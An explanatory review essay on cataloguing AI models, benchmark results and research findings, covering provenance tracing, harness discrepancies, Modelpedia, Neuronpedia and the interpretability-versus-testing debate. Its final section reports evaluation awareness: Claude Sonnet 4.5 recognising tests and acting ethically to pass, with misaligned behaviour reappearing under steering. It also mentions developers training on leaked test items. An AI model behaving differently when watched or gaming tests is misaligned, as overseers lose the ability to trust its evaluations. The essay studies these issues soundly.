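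In real collections, though, a model's nearest neighbour is often an exact copy, a quantised version or a sibling trained with slightly different settings, rather than its parent. For the Model Atlas, Horwitz and colleagues therefore added rules based on patterns they found on Hugging Face, where 99.4% of quantised models have no children and the parent has an earlier upload date than the child in 99.7% of pairs. If the models closest in weights were also uploaded closest in time, they are probably successive checkpoints, which belong in a chain. Otherwise they are probably siblings.

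The rules identified far more parents correctly than the earlier method:

| Family | Earlier method | Atlas rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

The test was somewhat easier than charting the whole website. To limit downloads, the researchers kept at most three childless models per parent, while a parent on the site can have thousands. They also used the parents named on a merged model's card when available. They say every rule contributed to accuracy, but on Stable Diffusion 2, leaving out the rule for duplicates raised accuracy from 85% to 89%.

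Horwitz and colleagues suggest using the atlas in disputes over who owns a model, but these methods are less reliable there because someone may be trying to hide a model's origin. Reordering a network's neurons moves its weights without changing its answers, which would make a copy look unrelated to the original. Upload dates also don't show when a model was created, so someone who stole an unpublished model and uploaded it first would appear to be its creator.

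Outsiders can't use the methods on closed models, because they can't obtain the weights. Researchers can instead ask closed models a fixed set of questions and compare the answers, but similar answers don't prove that one model's weights came from the other's. Both may have learned from the same data, or one may have learned from the other's answers.

### Inherited risks

A case from medicine shows why people want this information. Wang, Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, traced the use of PLIP, a model that connects medical images with text. Its developers trained it partly on 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge web collection in which investigators later found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. They also used posts from Twitter, which has since changed its data rules. The researchers found four other published healthcare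 models that relied on PLIP. This took more than 60 hours, mostly spent reading papers and other documents.

A search could have found the four models in seconds if each model had a machine-readable record of its sources. Wang, Iranzad and colleagues propose such records and have published more than 50. But the search would only have identified which models to examine. Nobody has shown that PLIP's 32,000 images included illegal ones, and a model that uses PLIP doesn't necessarily reproduce anything from its training data.

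Tracing also fails when a model disappears. Of 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified on Hugging Face, 1,612 were no longer there. Removing one copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 broke 3,038 references. The FAIR principles require a description of data to remain available even after the data are gone, and a catalogue of models could follow the same rule.

### LLaMA 65B's scores on MMLU

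Test results need at least as much context as models do. In 2023, people noticed that Hugging Face's leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA 65B a much lower score than Meta had reported for the same test, MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how staff investigated by running the test with three programs: one from the test's creators, one from Stanford's HELM evaluation software, and the one the leaderboard used, a harness from the research group EleutherAI.

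The programs worded the instructions slightly differently and used different methods to decide what the model had answered. Suppose the correct answer to a question is B, and the model gives the word "The" a 40% chance of coming next, the letter B 30%, C 20%, and A and D 5% each.

- The creators' program compares only the four letters. B is the most likely, so the model gets a point.
- HELM takes the text the model actually produces. That is "The", so the model gets no point.
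- The EleutherAI harness calculated the probability of each full answer, meaning the letter and the words after it. If the model gives the words of answer B a 10% chance after "B", the full answer has a probability of 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. If the words of answer C have a 20% chance after "C", the result is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. C wins, and the model gets no point.

Hugging Face ran all three on eight models, including these:

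| Model | Creators' program | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA scored higher than Falcon with two of the programs and lower with the third. No simple correction could convert one set of scores into another, because the harness lowered LLaMA's score by 15 points but raised GPT-NeoX's by about 7. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the creators' program. A catalogue therefore has to record the harness's version as well as its name.

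One solution is to retest every model using the same method. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) did this for major models, using the same five worked examples per subject and, except for Claude, the same prompts. It published all the prompts and the models' answers, and compared the scores with those the developers had reported. This is the best way to check self-reported scores, but repeating it for thousands of benchmarks would be very expensive.

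### Every Eval Ever

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, instead collect existing results and put them into a common format. The project, published in June 2026, has converters for popular harnesses and leaderboards. The table shows how the format could represent LLaMA's lower MMLU score:

| Part of the record | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and where the result came from | Hugging Face, independent of Meta, from a published article |
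| Model | Name, developer, and the service or software that ran it | LLaMA 65B, Meta, software not stated |
| Settings | Harness and version, randomness, length limit and so on | EleutherAI harness before its update, five worked examples |
| Result and metric | The score, its range, and whether higher is better | 48.8% accuracy, higher is better |
| Item-level file (optional) | Each prompt, answer and mark | Not included |

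LLaMA's higher score has its own record, which lists HELM as the harness. The project keeps both records and doesn't decide which score is right. Nobody can edit a record once the project accepts it. Instead, maintainers add a corrected record that points to the old one, or mark it as withdrawn, so that readers can still check earlier studies against the data they used.

The metric needs a precise description because different measures can have the same name. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Batzner and colleagues report two values, 5.47 and 8.79, for Llama-2-7B on the same text. The total prediction error was identical, but one program averaged it over tokens and the other over words, and this text has about 1.28 tokens per word. Someone who compared the two values might wrongly conclude that a change to the model had damaged it.

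By May 2026, the project had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 formats. Many of these records lack important details. About 99% of the results don't identify the service that ran the model, and an average of 23% of records across the formats include the setting for randomness. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and papers often leave out such details. Researchers may also have an interest in making their own models look good. The project's format can show who reported a score, but not whether the score is correct.

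The count of models is also too high, because some are listed under more than one name. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604. They rank seventh and eighth among the most tested models, but together they would be second. "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro" are also listed separately. The list even includes "Human", with 545 results. Correcting the spelling wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and combining their results could hide a real difference between them.

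### Checking a result item by item

Batzner and colleagues tested the value of item-level files by trying to reproduce HELM's published results. They ran three older open-weight models on 14 benchmarks and compared each mark with the official one. To make sure they were comparing the same items, they computed a hash (a short code that changes if the text changes) from each prompt and its correct answer.

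On one benchmark, where models judge whether two product descriptions refer to the same item, none of the codes matched. Both sides had 1,000 examples with the same identification numbers, but the examples were different. HELM picks them at random from a table, and a newer version of a standard data-processing library had put the table's rows in a different order. Anyone relying on the identification numbers would have compared answers to different questions.

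In the official run of a reasoning benchmark, a Pythia model's answers were blank and earned no marks. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a new line, which HELM treated as the end of the answer. The new run, with different software, produced real answers, some of them correct. An average score alone would have made the official run look like a failure of reasoning. The item-level file showed the blanks, but the team had to examine HELM's own logs and code to find the cause.

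### OpenEval

*Every Eval Ever* is organized by test run, and item-level files are optional. OpenEval, the database presented in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), is organized by test item. Each entry contains a question, its reference answer and the responses of different models, with the exact prompt, model settings and one or more scores for each response. OpenEval has more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, but from only 444 models. It is better for studying whether a test works, while *Every Eval Ever* is better for finding reported scores.

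Researchers can use such data to calculate an item's discrimination, which here means the correlation between models' scores on that item and their total scores on all the others. A good item has a clearly positive value because strong models answer it correctly more often than weak ones. The value was 0.84 for one MMLU item but close to zero or negative for others. A near-zero or negative value can mean that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. Researchers can also use the data for item response theory.

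bAbI Task 15 is a simple deduction test. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model has to say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped about 1,000 items by which models tended to answer them correctly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" formed one group, nearly all the "wolf" items formed another, and "mouse" and "cat" items made up most of the third. If the test measured only deduction, the groups shouldn't depend much on which animal was the right answer. Some models apparently did better on certain items because they tended to answer with a particular animal. Changing the animals in each item while keeping the logic the same would test this.

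### Leaked items and upkeep

Publishing test items increases the risk of contamination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers can use a public list of items to remove them from their training data. This only works if developers want to remove them. A developer who wants a high score could use the same list to train on the answers, and OpenEval's stored responses would provide more training material.

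The paper also suggests that maintainers could release data more safely by publishing items after a delay, limiting access to researchers who accept certain conditions, or keeping some items secret. If a model did much better on the public items than on equally difficult secret ones, that would suggest contamination. According to the paper, nobody has yet shown how well these measures work in practice. Outsiders also can't check items for errors if they can't see them.

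Catalogues also need maintenance, because harnesses change their file formats, models get new names, and people find errors in old results. Both projects rely heavily on voluntary contributions, and *Every Eval Ever* offers co-authorship to people who contribute substantially. Sharing existing results still costs far less than rerunning the tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all the tests in *Every Eval Ever* with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000. The estimate assumes short questions and answers, so the real cost would be higher for tests in which AI agents work for hours.

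Item-level records are especially valuable for closed models, because outsiders cannot test a closed model again after the company withdraws it. Researchers who suspect that a faulty harness produced an old score can then check only the saved prompts and answers, if anyone kept them.

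## What can a catalogue of findings tell us?

A catalogue of test results can show how accurately Sybil, the lung cancer model, predicts cancer. It has no place to record that two ECG electrodes accounted for half of one patient's predicted risk, or that Sybil responds weakly to malignant nodules near the edge of the lung. Sobieski and colleagues published both findings in their audit, but a hospital that hasn't heard of the audit is unlikely to see them. Biecek and colleagues therefore want a separate catalogue for what researchers discover about particular models.

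### Findings, papers, model cards and scores

A finding is a specific claim about how an identified, released model behaves or works, together with the evidence for it. One paper can contain several findings, some much better supported than others. In the Sybil audit, the electrode result concerns one patient, while the evidence that Sybil responds weakly near the edge of the lung comes from 20 nodules inserted at hundreds of positions. A catalogue that listed only papers would hide this difference. Model cards usually come from whoever released the model and rarely cover later research, and benchmark scores don't explain why a model behaves as it does.

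Bernat, Płudowski and colleagues (2026) published a prototype of such a catalogue, *Modelpedia*, in September. Its nine authors include five of the six people who wrote *The Case for Model Science*, so it implements their own proposal and isn't independent support for it.

Modelpedia accepts a claim only if the model existed before the study and the researchers didn't train it themselves. This rule excludes the many claims researchers make about their own new models, but also some of the most useful results about model failures. A strict reading excludes DeGrave and colleagues' audit of X-ray classifiers, because they trained the classifiers themselves, and Betley and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o gave harmful answers after they fine-tuned it.

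### The proposed repository

Biecek and colleagues think it may be too early to design the platform in detail, but they set five requirements for it:

- No single commercial lab should control it. A company might be tempted to leave out findings about its own models.
- Someone has to verify contributions before they count as knowledge.
- Contributors need a shared vocabulary for the parts of models and for their behaviours. Otherwise one team may record a "texture bias" and another a "spurious cue", and nobody will notice that they found the same fault.
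- Funding has to last for many years, because the catalogue will quickly lose its value without upkeep.
- There must be a procedure for findings that could help attackers, such as informing the developer before publishing them.

The proposed catalogue would resemble Wikipedia, with each entry describing one finding about one version of a model and linking to material that lets others reproduce it. A non-profit consortium would run the platform and offer several tiers of verification. The proposal doesn't define the tiers, but the most important distinction is between confirming that a paper makes a claim and confirming that the claim is true. A careful reader can do the first in a few minutes, while the second may require a new experiment.

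### The MITRE ATT&CK precedent

Biecek and colleagues' main precedent is ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of how attackers behave in computer networks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began it in 2013 for exercises on its own network (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). In these exercises, one team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them, and both needed the same names for the same actions. The catalogue calls an attacker's goal a tactic and a way of achieving it a technique. For example, obtaining passwords is a tactic, and copying them from a computer's memory is a technique.

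The first public version of ATT&CK, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The latest covers company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), these three parts together have 39 tactics, 383 techniques and 552 more specific sub-techniques, 974 in total. Biecek and colleagues write of "thousands" of tactics and techniques, which is too high unless they also count ATT&CK's entries on attackers, malicious software and methods of detection. The smaller number is a strength, because MITRE deliberately chose a level of detail between broad stages of an attack and individual pieces of malicious code, so that defenders can learn the vocabulary and use it.

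MITRE bases entries mainly on public reports of real attacks, but also uses published research on techniques that attackers are likely to adopt. Most incidents never become public. Strom and colleagues explain that contributors can often describe the technique used in such an incident without revealing sensitive details, and MITRE considers these descriptions as evidence. AI companies could likewise report faults from their internal tests while leaving out sensitive details.

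A catalogue of findings needs different evidence, however. An ATT&CK entry only has to establish that attackers use a technique, and one well-documented attack proves that. One patient's scan proves that electrodes can raise Sybil's risk estimate, but a hospital also needs to know how often this happens and whether it happens with its own version of the model. The catalogue therefore has to describe how widely each finding applies, as well as the finding itself.

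ATT&CK is also a weaker precedent for a consortium than Biecek and colleagues suggest, because MITRE runs it alone. In February 2026 MITRE announced an independent council of people from government, industry and universities, but its *ATT&CK Advisory Council* limits them to advising on matters such as quality standards and long-term funding.

For a fault in one version of one model, the closer comparison may be the CVE programme, a list of individual flaws in particular software products, which MITRE also runs. Its recent history shows why lasting funds are on the list of requirements. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA extended the programme's contract in April 2025, one day before it was due to expire. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that a new contract has since removed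 the deadline. In 2025 the programme was about 25 years old, and security teams worldwide depended on it. Emergency funding would be much harder to get for a new catalogue with few users.

### What Neuronpedia contains

Neuronpedia, the other platform Biecek and colleagues want to learn from, is a public website for examining the insides of open-weight models. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023. It holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data for models ranging from GPT-2 small to recent releases from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Users can search more than 50 million internal directions, read the texts that activate a direction most strongly, and steer a model along it. Its supporters include Anthropic and charitable funders, and several of its featured tools come from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This support doesn't imply that any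 lab controls the site, but a findings catalogue with the same funders would need clear rules about who decides what goes in.

The site makes it much quicker to find something worth testing. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. To find an induction head in a small Qwen model, they ranked its 192 heads by how strongly each one attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. On a text about a beetle, the head they chose did this whenever the species name was repeated. The ranking shows where a head attends, but someone would have to switch this head off to learn whether the model needs it to repeat the name.

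Most of the directions are features found by sparse autoencoders, and many have labels written by another language model. Neuronpedia's page for feature 46012 in layer 53 of Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT has the label "for and let loops with j", written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When active, the feature makes the letter j more likely, along with letters for similar sounds in Arabic, Hindi and Thai. That looks more like a feature for the letter than one for programming loops. The label could still fairly describe the texts that activate the feature, since programmers often name a loop's counter j. The page has no score for how well the label fits.

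To turn this label into a finding, researchers would first need a claim that could be false, such as "this feature responds to j in loops but not elsewhere". They could test it by running Gemma on loops with j, loops with i, ordinary words containing j, and Arabic text. If the feature also responded to the last two, the label would be too narrow. They could then remove the feature while Gemma writes code, count how often it picks the wrong counter, and compare that with the count when they remove random features instead. Even successful tests would not show how Gemma computes the feature. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes methods that find the variables in a model from methods that find how the model computes them, and a labelled feature is at best a variable.

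Lin and Chanin (2026), who work at Neuronpedia, acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that automatic labelling involves many "vibes-based" choices, such as how to word the request and which data to show the labelling model. Scoring a label costs even more than producing it. They tried three cheaper scoring methods. One almost always gave very bad scores, and they call the most successful one extremely hacky.

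### How Modelpedia chooses papers

Bernat and colleagues start from published papers instead of activations. They downloaded the abstracts and reviews of papers accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024 and 2025, then used a keyword score to decide which papers to read in full. The keywords belong to seven groups, and each group contributes

w · min(m, c)

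points, where m is the number of different keywords found, w is the group's weight and c is the most keywords that can count. A word in the reviews counts only if at least half of the paper's reviewers used it. The table scores an invented paper.

| Keyword group | Abstract | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation methods ("activation patching") | 3 found: 2.0 × min(3, 2) = 4.0 | 1 found: 2.0 × min(1, 3) = 2.0 |
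| Model names ("CLIP") | 1 found: 2.0 × min(1, 2) = 2.0 | 1 found: 1.5 × min(1, 2) = 1.5 |
| Behaviour ("shortcut") | 1 found: 1.0 × min(1, 2) = 1.0 | None |
| Finding phrases ("we find") | 1 found: 1.0 × min(1, 2) = 1.0 | Not used |
| Method phrases ("we propose") | 1 found: −0.5 × min(1, 2) = −0.5 | Not used |
| Analysis phrases ("reveals that") | Not used | 1 found: 1.0 × min(1, 4) = 1.0 |
| Proposal phrases ("proposed method") | Not used | 1 found: −2.0 × min(1, 3) = −2.0 |
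| Total | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The paper scores 10, which passes the threshold of 8. The weights strongly favour research on explanations. Explanation keywords alone can earn 4 points from the abstract and 6 from the reviews, so a paper can qualify without naming any model. Model names alone can earn at most 7, which is not enough to pass. A paper can also lose up to 7 points for proposing a method, even if it also reveals a serious fault in an existing model.

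### From a paper to a record

The score selected 972 papers. A program converts each one to text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, drafts the findings from that text. Each record should name the model version, the dataset, the method, the general concept and the source. Qwen must also list every model and result in the paper and give a reason for any that doesn't produce a finding. This is sensible, because a person can then check what Qwen rejected as well as what it accepted.

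Qwen has to quote the paper to support the names it extracts. An ordinary program checks the quotations by comparing their main words with the text. This should catch most invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can pass even if it doesn't support the claim.

The next program compares each name with those already in the catalogue. If it finds no match, Qwen decides whether the name should have its own entry. It accepted Stanford Alpaca, a dataset, but rejected SGD, a general training method. Bernat and colleagues give "GPT-4o" and "ChatGPT-4o" as names that clearly refer to the same model, but they may refer to different weights, because ChatGPT is a product whose underlying model can change.

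Finally, Qwen chooses concept labels from a fixed list. It must quote the part of a concept's definition that fits, and it can leave the label blank. For example, it labelled a finding about Sybil "feature interaction" because the study tested whether nodules affect the risk jointly, although the study found only limited interactions. Someone who searches for models with feature interactions would get a finding that mostly reports their absence. The label shows only what the study tested, so users have to open the record to learn the result.

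This process produced 1,026 findings. Bernat and colleagues then used another language model, Claude Opus 5, to check them. It confirmed every finding but disagreed about the "key metric", the main measurement behind the claim, in about 20% of records (roughly 205). The researchers call this a small discrepancy, but a wrong measurement could seriously mislead anyone who relies on the record without reading the paper.

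A check that rejects nothing is hard to interpret. The findings may all be accurate summaries, or Claude may have been too ready to agree. To find out which, the team could add some records with deliberate errors and count how many Claude catches, and have people compare a random sample of the real records with the papers. The check covers only whether a record matches its paper. Bernat and colleagues say they don't judge whether the papers' methods or claims are correct.

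### Record FX-003

Record FX-003 shows how much a caveat can matter. It concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption matches an image. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Baniecki and colleagues used a method called FIXLIP to find pairs of caption words and image patches that jointly affect the match. In one example, the strongest pair was the caption word "doll" and a patch showing the printed word "dollar". CLIP seems to have made the correct match because of the similar spelling, not because it recognised a doll.

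The method relies on an interaction index. Suppose that hiding parts of the input gives these match scores: 0.30 with both the word and the patch visible, 0.22 with only the word, 0.21 with only the patch, and 0.20 with neither. The interaction is

0.30 − 0.22 − 0.21 + 0.20 = 0.07

so the two parts together add 0.07 more than the sum of their separate effects. The full index averages this calculation over many combinations of the other words and patches. These numbers are invented, and the record itself gives none.

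The automatically extracted record includes the caveat that this is a single map, and that the paper doesn't report how often the effect occurs or what happens when someone removes only the printed word. The record therefore supports an explanation of one prediction, but not a general claim that printed text drives CLIP's matching. Bernat and colleagues overlook this when they introduce the record as describing CLIP's strong bias towards text in images.

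FX-003 also lacks two of the five things a record should have. It names no dataset and lists the CLIP version as unspecified in the source. Biecek and colleagues report that CLIP has more than 3,000 variants, so a user can't tell which one the example came from. Stating these gaps is better than guessing. But the record is labelled "shortcut", and anyone who only counted the records with that label would give this one example as much weight as a study of 10,000 images.

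### What the counts show

Of the papers selected from ICLR 2025, about 45% contained no finding, and none contained more than five. Most findings involved one model and one dataset. Llama, GPT and Mistral were the most popular language models. Researchers mostly used ImageNet and COCO to study vision models, but used a much wider range of datasets to study language models.

These counts describe papers that one conference accepted and that passed a filter favouring explanation research. They are a reasonable guide to that literature, but not to AI research as a whole. The 45% figure shows that the filter lets in many papers without findings, but not how many findings it missed. If the selected papers were the top 15%, about 5,500 papers were left out. If one in ten of those contained a single finding, the catalogue would be missing about 550 findings. Bernat and colleagues plan to process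 the rest eventually, but reading a random sample of 100 excluded papers would give a rough estimate of the missed findings much sooner.

The number of findings about a model also depends on how many people study it. Llama may have more recorded faults than a rival simply because researchers can download it and know it well. A company that picks the model with the fewest entries might be picking one that nobody has examined. Strom and colleagues similarly warn that ATT&CK records known behaviour and isn't a checklist that defenders can complete.

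### Is the evidence really correlational?

The most striking claim in *Modelpedia* is that most findings rest on correlational evidence. Bernat and colleagues call this concerning because correlation reveals little about why a model behaves as it does. But their definitions of evidence differ from the usual ones:

- Observational evidence describes a pattern without measuring it against a reference.
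- Correlational evidence compares a measurement across models, layers, sizes or conditions, with nothing inside the model altered.
- Interventional evidence comes from deliberately changing something in the model, with a significantly different output as a result.

A controlled change to the input alters nothing inside the model, so a study that makes one appears to count as correlational under these definitions. In their GPT-4 example, the model compared pairs of answers and, like human raters, preferred good style to factual accuracy, which confirms that the correlational class includes comparisons of behaviour. The table below applies the definitions to this and other studies, and the middle two rows show the problem.

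| What researchers did | What they changed | Class under the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the activations of attention heads in GPT-2 small | The model's internals | Interventional |
| Removed and inserted nodules in the scans given to Sybil | The input | Correlational |
| Swapped the letters on chest X-rays | The input | Correlational |
| Compared GPT-4's ratings with people's ratings | Nothing | Correlational |

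When researchers change only the nodule and Sybil's predicted risk changes, they have causal evidence that the nodule affects the output. Scientists test drugs on patients in a similar way, without altering the patients' cells directly. Some of the findings classed as correlational probably come from good experiments on inputs, so the catalogue can't show that most researchers rely on correlation alone. Someone would need to sort those findings again to learn how many come from such experiments.

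The definitions capture a real difference between experiments on a model's inputs and experiments on its internals. An experiment on inputs doesn't show which computation inside Sybil responds to the nodule, and repairing that computation usually requires changing the model's internals. If "interventional" covers only experiments that change internals, the small number of interventional findings is informative. It is even more informative because the filter favored papers with terms such as "activation patching", which should have increased the share of these findings.

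The catalogue had almost no interventional findings about closed models. This is weak evidence about researchers' habits because, as Bernat and colleagues recognise, outsiders can't change the internals of a model they can't download. Companies can run such experiments on their own models, but they often publish them outside conferences. Anthropic's concept-swapping experiments on Claude, for example, appeared on the company's website, so a catalogue based on ICLR papers would have missed them.

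A better record would have separate fields for what the researchers changed (nothing, the input, the internals or the training) and what they compared it with. Both are needed for entries like FX-003, which is classed as observational even though FIXLIP produced the map by repeatedly hiding parts of the input.

### Contradictory, outdated and negative findings

A catalogue is most useful when it brings together results that readers would not otherwise compare. Modelpedia isn't yet designed for this. Its entries can show that a finding builds on another paper or was compared with it, but there is no separate category for contradicting it. The "related findings" field appears only when several findings come from the same source, so two papers that disagree about the same model may not be linked.

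A catalogue also needs enough detail for readers to resolve apparent contradictions. For instance, the two success rates reported for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task may differ only because the studies scored the answers differently. A record would therefore need to include the exact scoring rule, the prompts, the model version and a link to the conflicting result.

Outdated findings should be treated differently from false ones. GPT-4's trouble counting 29 letters is still a fact about the version that researchers tested, even if no newer model has the problem. MITRE revokes an entry when another one replaces it, and deprecates an entry that is no longer useful and has no replacement. It keeps deprecated entries in its data. This helped in October 2026, when it restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared several versions earlier. The status of a finding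 about a model should also show whether people still use the tested version, since a fault in an old model matters as long as hospitals or companies run it.

The shared vocabulary will change too. In April 2026, MITRE split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* for that month. If curators of findings later split "shortcut" into several concepts, they must reclassify the old records, and a researcher who counted shortcuts before the change will need the earlier version of the catalogue to reproduce the count. MITRE keeps old versions of its whole website for such purposes.

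Negative findings are the hardest to collect. Bernat and colleagues complain that the public record reflects "what was publishable, not what was learned", but their catalogue has the same bias because it so far draws on accepted papers. Suppose 20 teams separately test a model for a shortcut it doesn't have, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only teams with a positive result publish, the catalogue could list a false alarm without any of the negative results.

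Modelpedia's definitions make the problem worse because they count evidence as interventional only if the output changes significantly. If researchers disable part of a model and the output doesn't change, the result fits none of the three classes, even though it can rule out a proposed mechanism.

A catalogue based on conference papers can miss results such as a failed replication of the Jacobian lens, the tool from Anthropic's Claude experiments. Neuronpedia offered the lens for 12 models by July 2026 (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Welcome to the J-Space*). A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, compares it with the logit lens, an older method that reads a model's middle layers as if they were its last. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers on GPT-2 small, and better at only one of 23 on GPT-2 medium, by a trivial margin. These are small, old models, so the result doesn't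 refute the work on Claude. But someone about to use the lens on GPT-2 would want to know about it, and would be more likely to see it if the catalogue accepted forum posts, marked them as unreviewed, and linked them to the claims they dispute.

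## Is understanding a model's internals necessary for trusting it?

A hospital that checks a catalogue and finds nothing worrying about a model still has to decide whether to use it. It could rely on tests alone, or it could first require an explanation of how the model works. Researchers disagree about whether such an explanation is necessary, and some now study the question with experiments in which investigators search a model for a deliberately planted behaviour.

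### Why tests may not be enough

Biecek and colleagues give two reasons for doubting tests. Testers can only check the conditions they anticipate, and the worst failures may happen under other conditions. A model may also pass because it has learned to recognise when it is being tested.

Tests can miss rare failures even when they closely resemble real use. If a model fails on a share p of queries, it passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. A model could therefore pass 3,000 tests and still fail on 0.1% of queries. ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion queries a day, so that rate would mean over 2.5 million failures daily. Monitoring would reveal some of them, but only after they happened.

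Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how this ability disrupted Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same year. The rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions, unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

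The true rate in ordinary use could be higher than 8%, because the steering removed only part of the awareness, or lower, because the steering itself may have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic a good reason not to take the 0% at face value.

This is a strong argument for access to a model's internals, but a weaker one for needing to understand them. The researchers got their direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and knew little about how the model recognised tests. More realistic tests might have worked too, although Google DeepMind's researchers expect such tests to be very difficult to build in the long run.

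Internal explanations don't automatically solve the problem of unforeseen conditions either, because researchers develop them on inputs they have chosen. An explanation helps only if it correctly predicts what the model does on other inputs. For example, researchers used their explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses a name to correctly predict which new sentences would cause errors.

### The case for certifying opaque systems

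People already rely on many things they can't explain. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose mechanism is still not fully understood. Clinical trials showed that it works, and patients take it because they trust their doctors and pharmacists.

Afroogh and colleagues want to certify AI systems in a similar way. Each field would have standard tests and a panel of experts, and a certificate would record how well a system performed under controlled conditions. Other experts would keep challenging the system's outputs, and auditors would track its accuracy in different settings. Developers would still study models' internals to find faults, improve performance and evaluate safety, but users wouldn't need an explanation of how a system works.

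They mainly criticize explanations meant to win users' trust, which often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. They argue that a faithful explanation of a complex model is too complicated for most users, while a simple one leaves out or distorts what the model does. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The biased system caused this drop and the explanations failed to prevent it, so the study doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm. They also cite a study in which people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as real ones, which is more direct evidence against using explanations to build trust.

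The comparison with medicine is weaker for general-purpose language models. Drug trials are useful because later patients resemble the ones who took part, whereas people constantly find new uses for a language model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. The comparison works better for a model like Sybil, which does one job with fixed weights and has no obvious way to recognise a test.

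Even for such models, experts have to choose the right tests. A panel that checked the COVID-19 classifiers only on held-out images from the same dataset would have approved them. Afroogh and colleagues mention a sepsis prediction model that had learned to detect hospital workflow patterns instead of the disease. Experts who checked its predictions in a hospital with those patterns could have certified it too. Testing it at hospitals with different workflows might reveal the fault without anyone looking inside the model.

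Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that certification could also become slow and favour powerful interests. Experts have their own biases, and people without access to certified advice could be disadvantaged.

### Are internal explanations too partial?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott raise a different objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They doubt that anyone can explain a large model by tracing its neurons and circuits. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, nobody would need such a large model. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

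They also think the field's record is poor. Researchers at DeepMind spent months on a model with 70 billion weights and found components that seemed to perform a task. The components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so they explained at most part of how the model did the task. In another example, sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

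A model's size is a convincing reason to doubt that it can be explained completely, but many practical questions are narrower. For example, "the lettering on the film changed the diagnosis" explains one prediction, and it can be true even though the classifier has millions of weights. Explanations can miss unusual cases, but so can tests, so this weakness doesn't by itself favour testing over explanation.

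Hendrycks and Hiscott see value in looking inside models, but they prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 was work of this kind. They disagree with mechanistic interpretability researchers mainly about how much detail is useful.

### Judging interpretability by concrete tasks

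Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came to a similar view after years of trying to reverse-engineer models. In late 2025 it announced that it would instead judge its work by results on concrete tasks, such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk summarised on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Nanda (2025) argued for choosing tasks connected to specific safety goals. The team recommends trying simple methods first, including asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and using complicated ones only if these fail.

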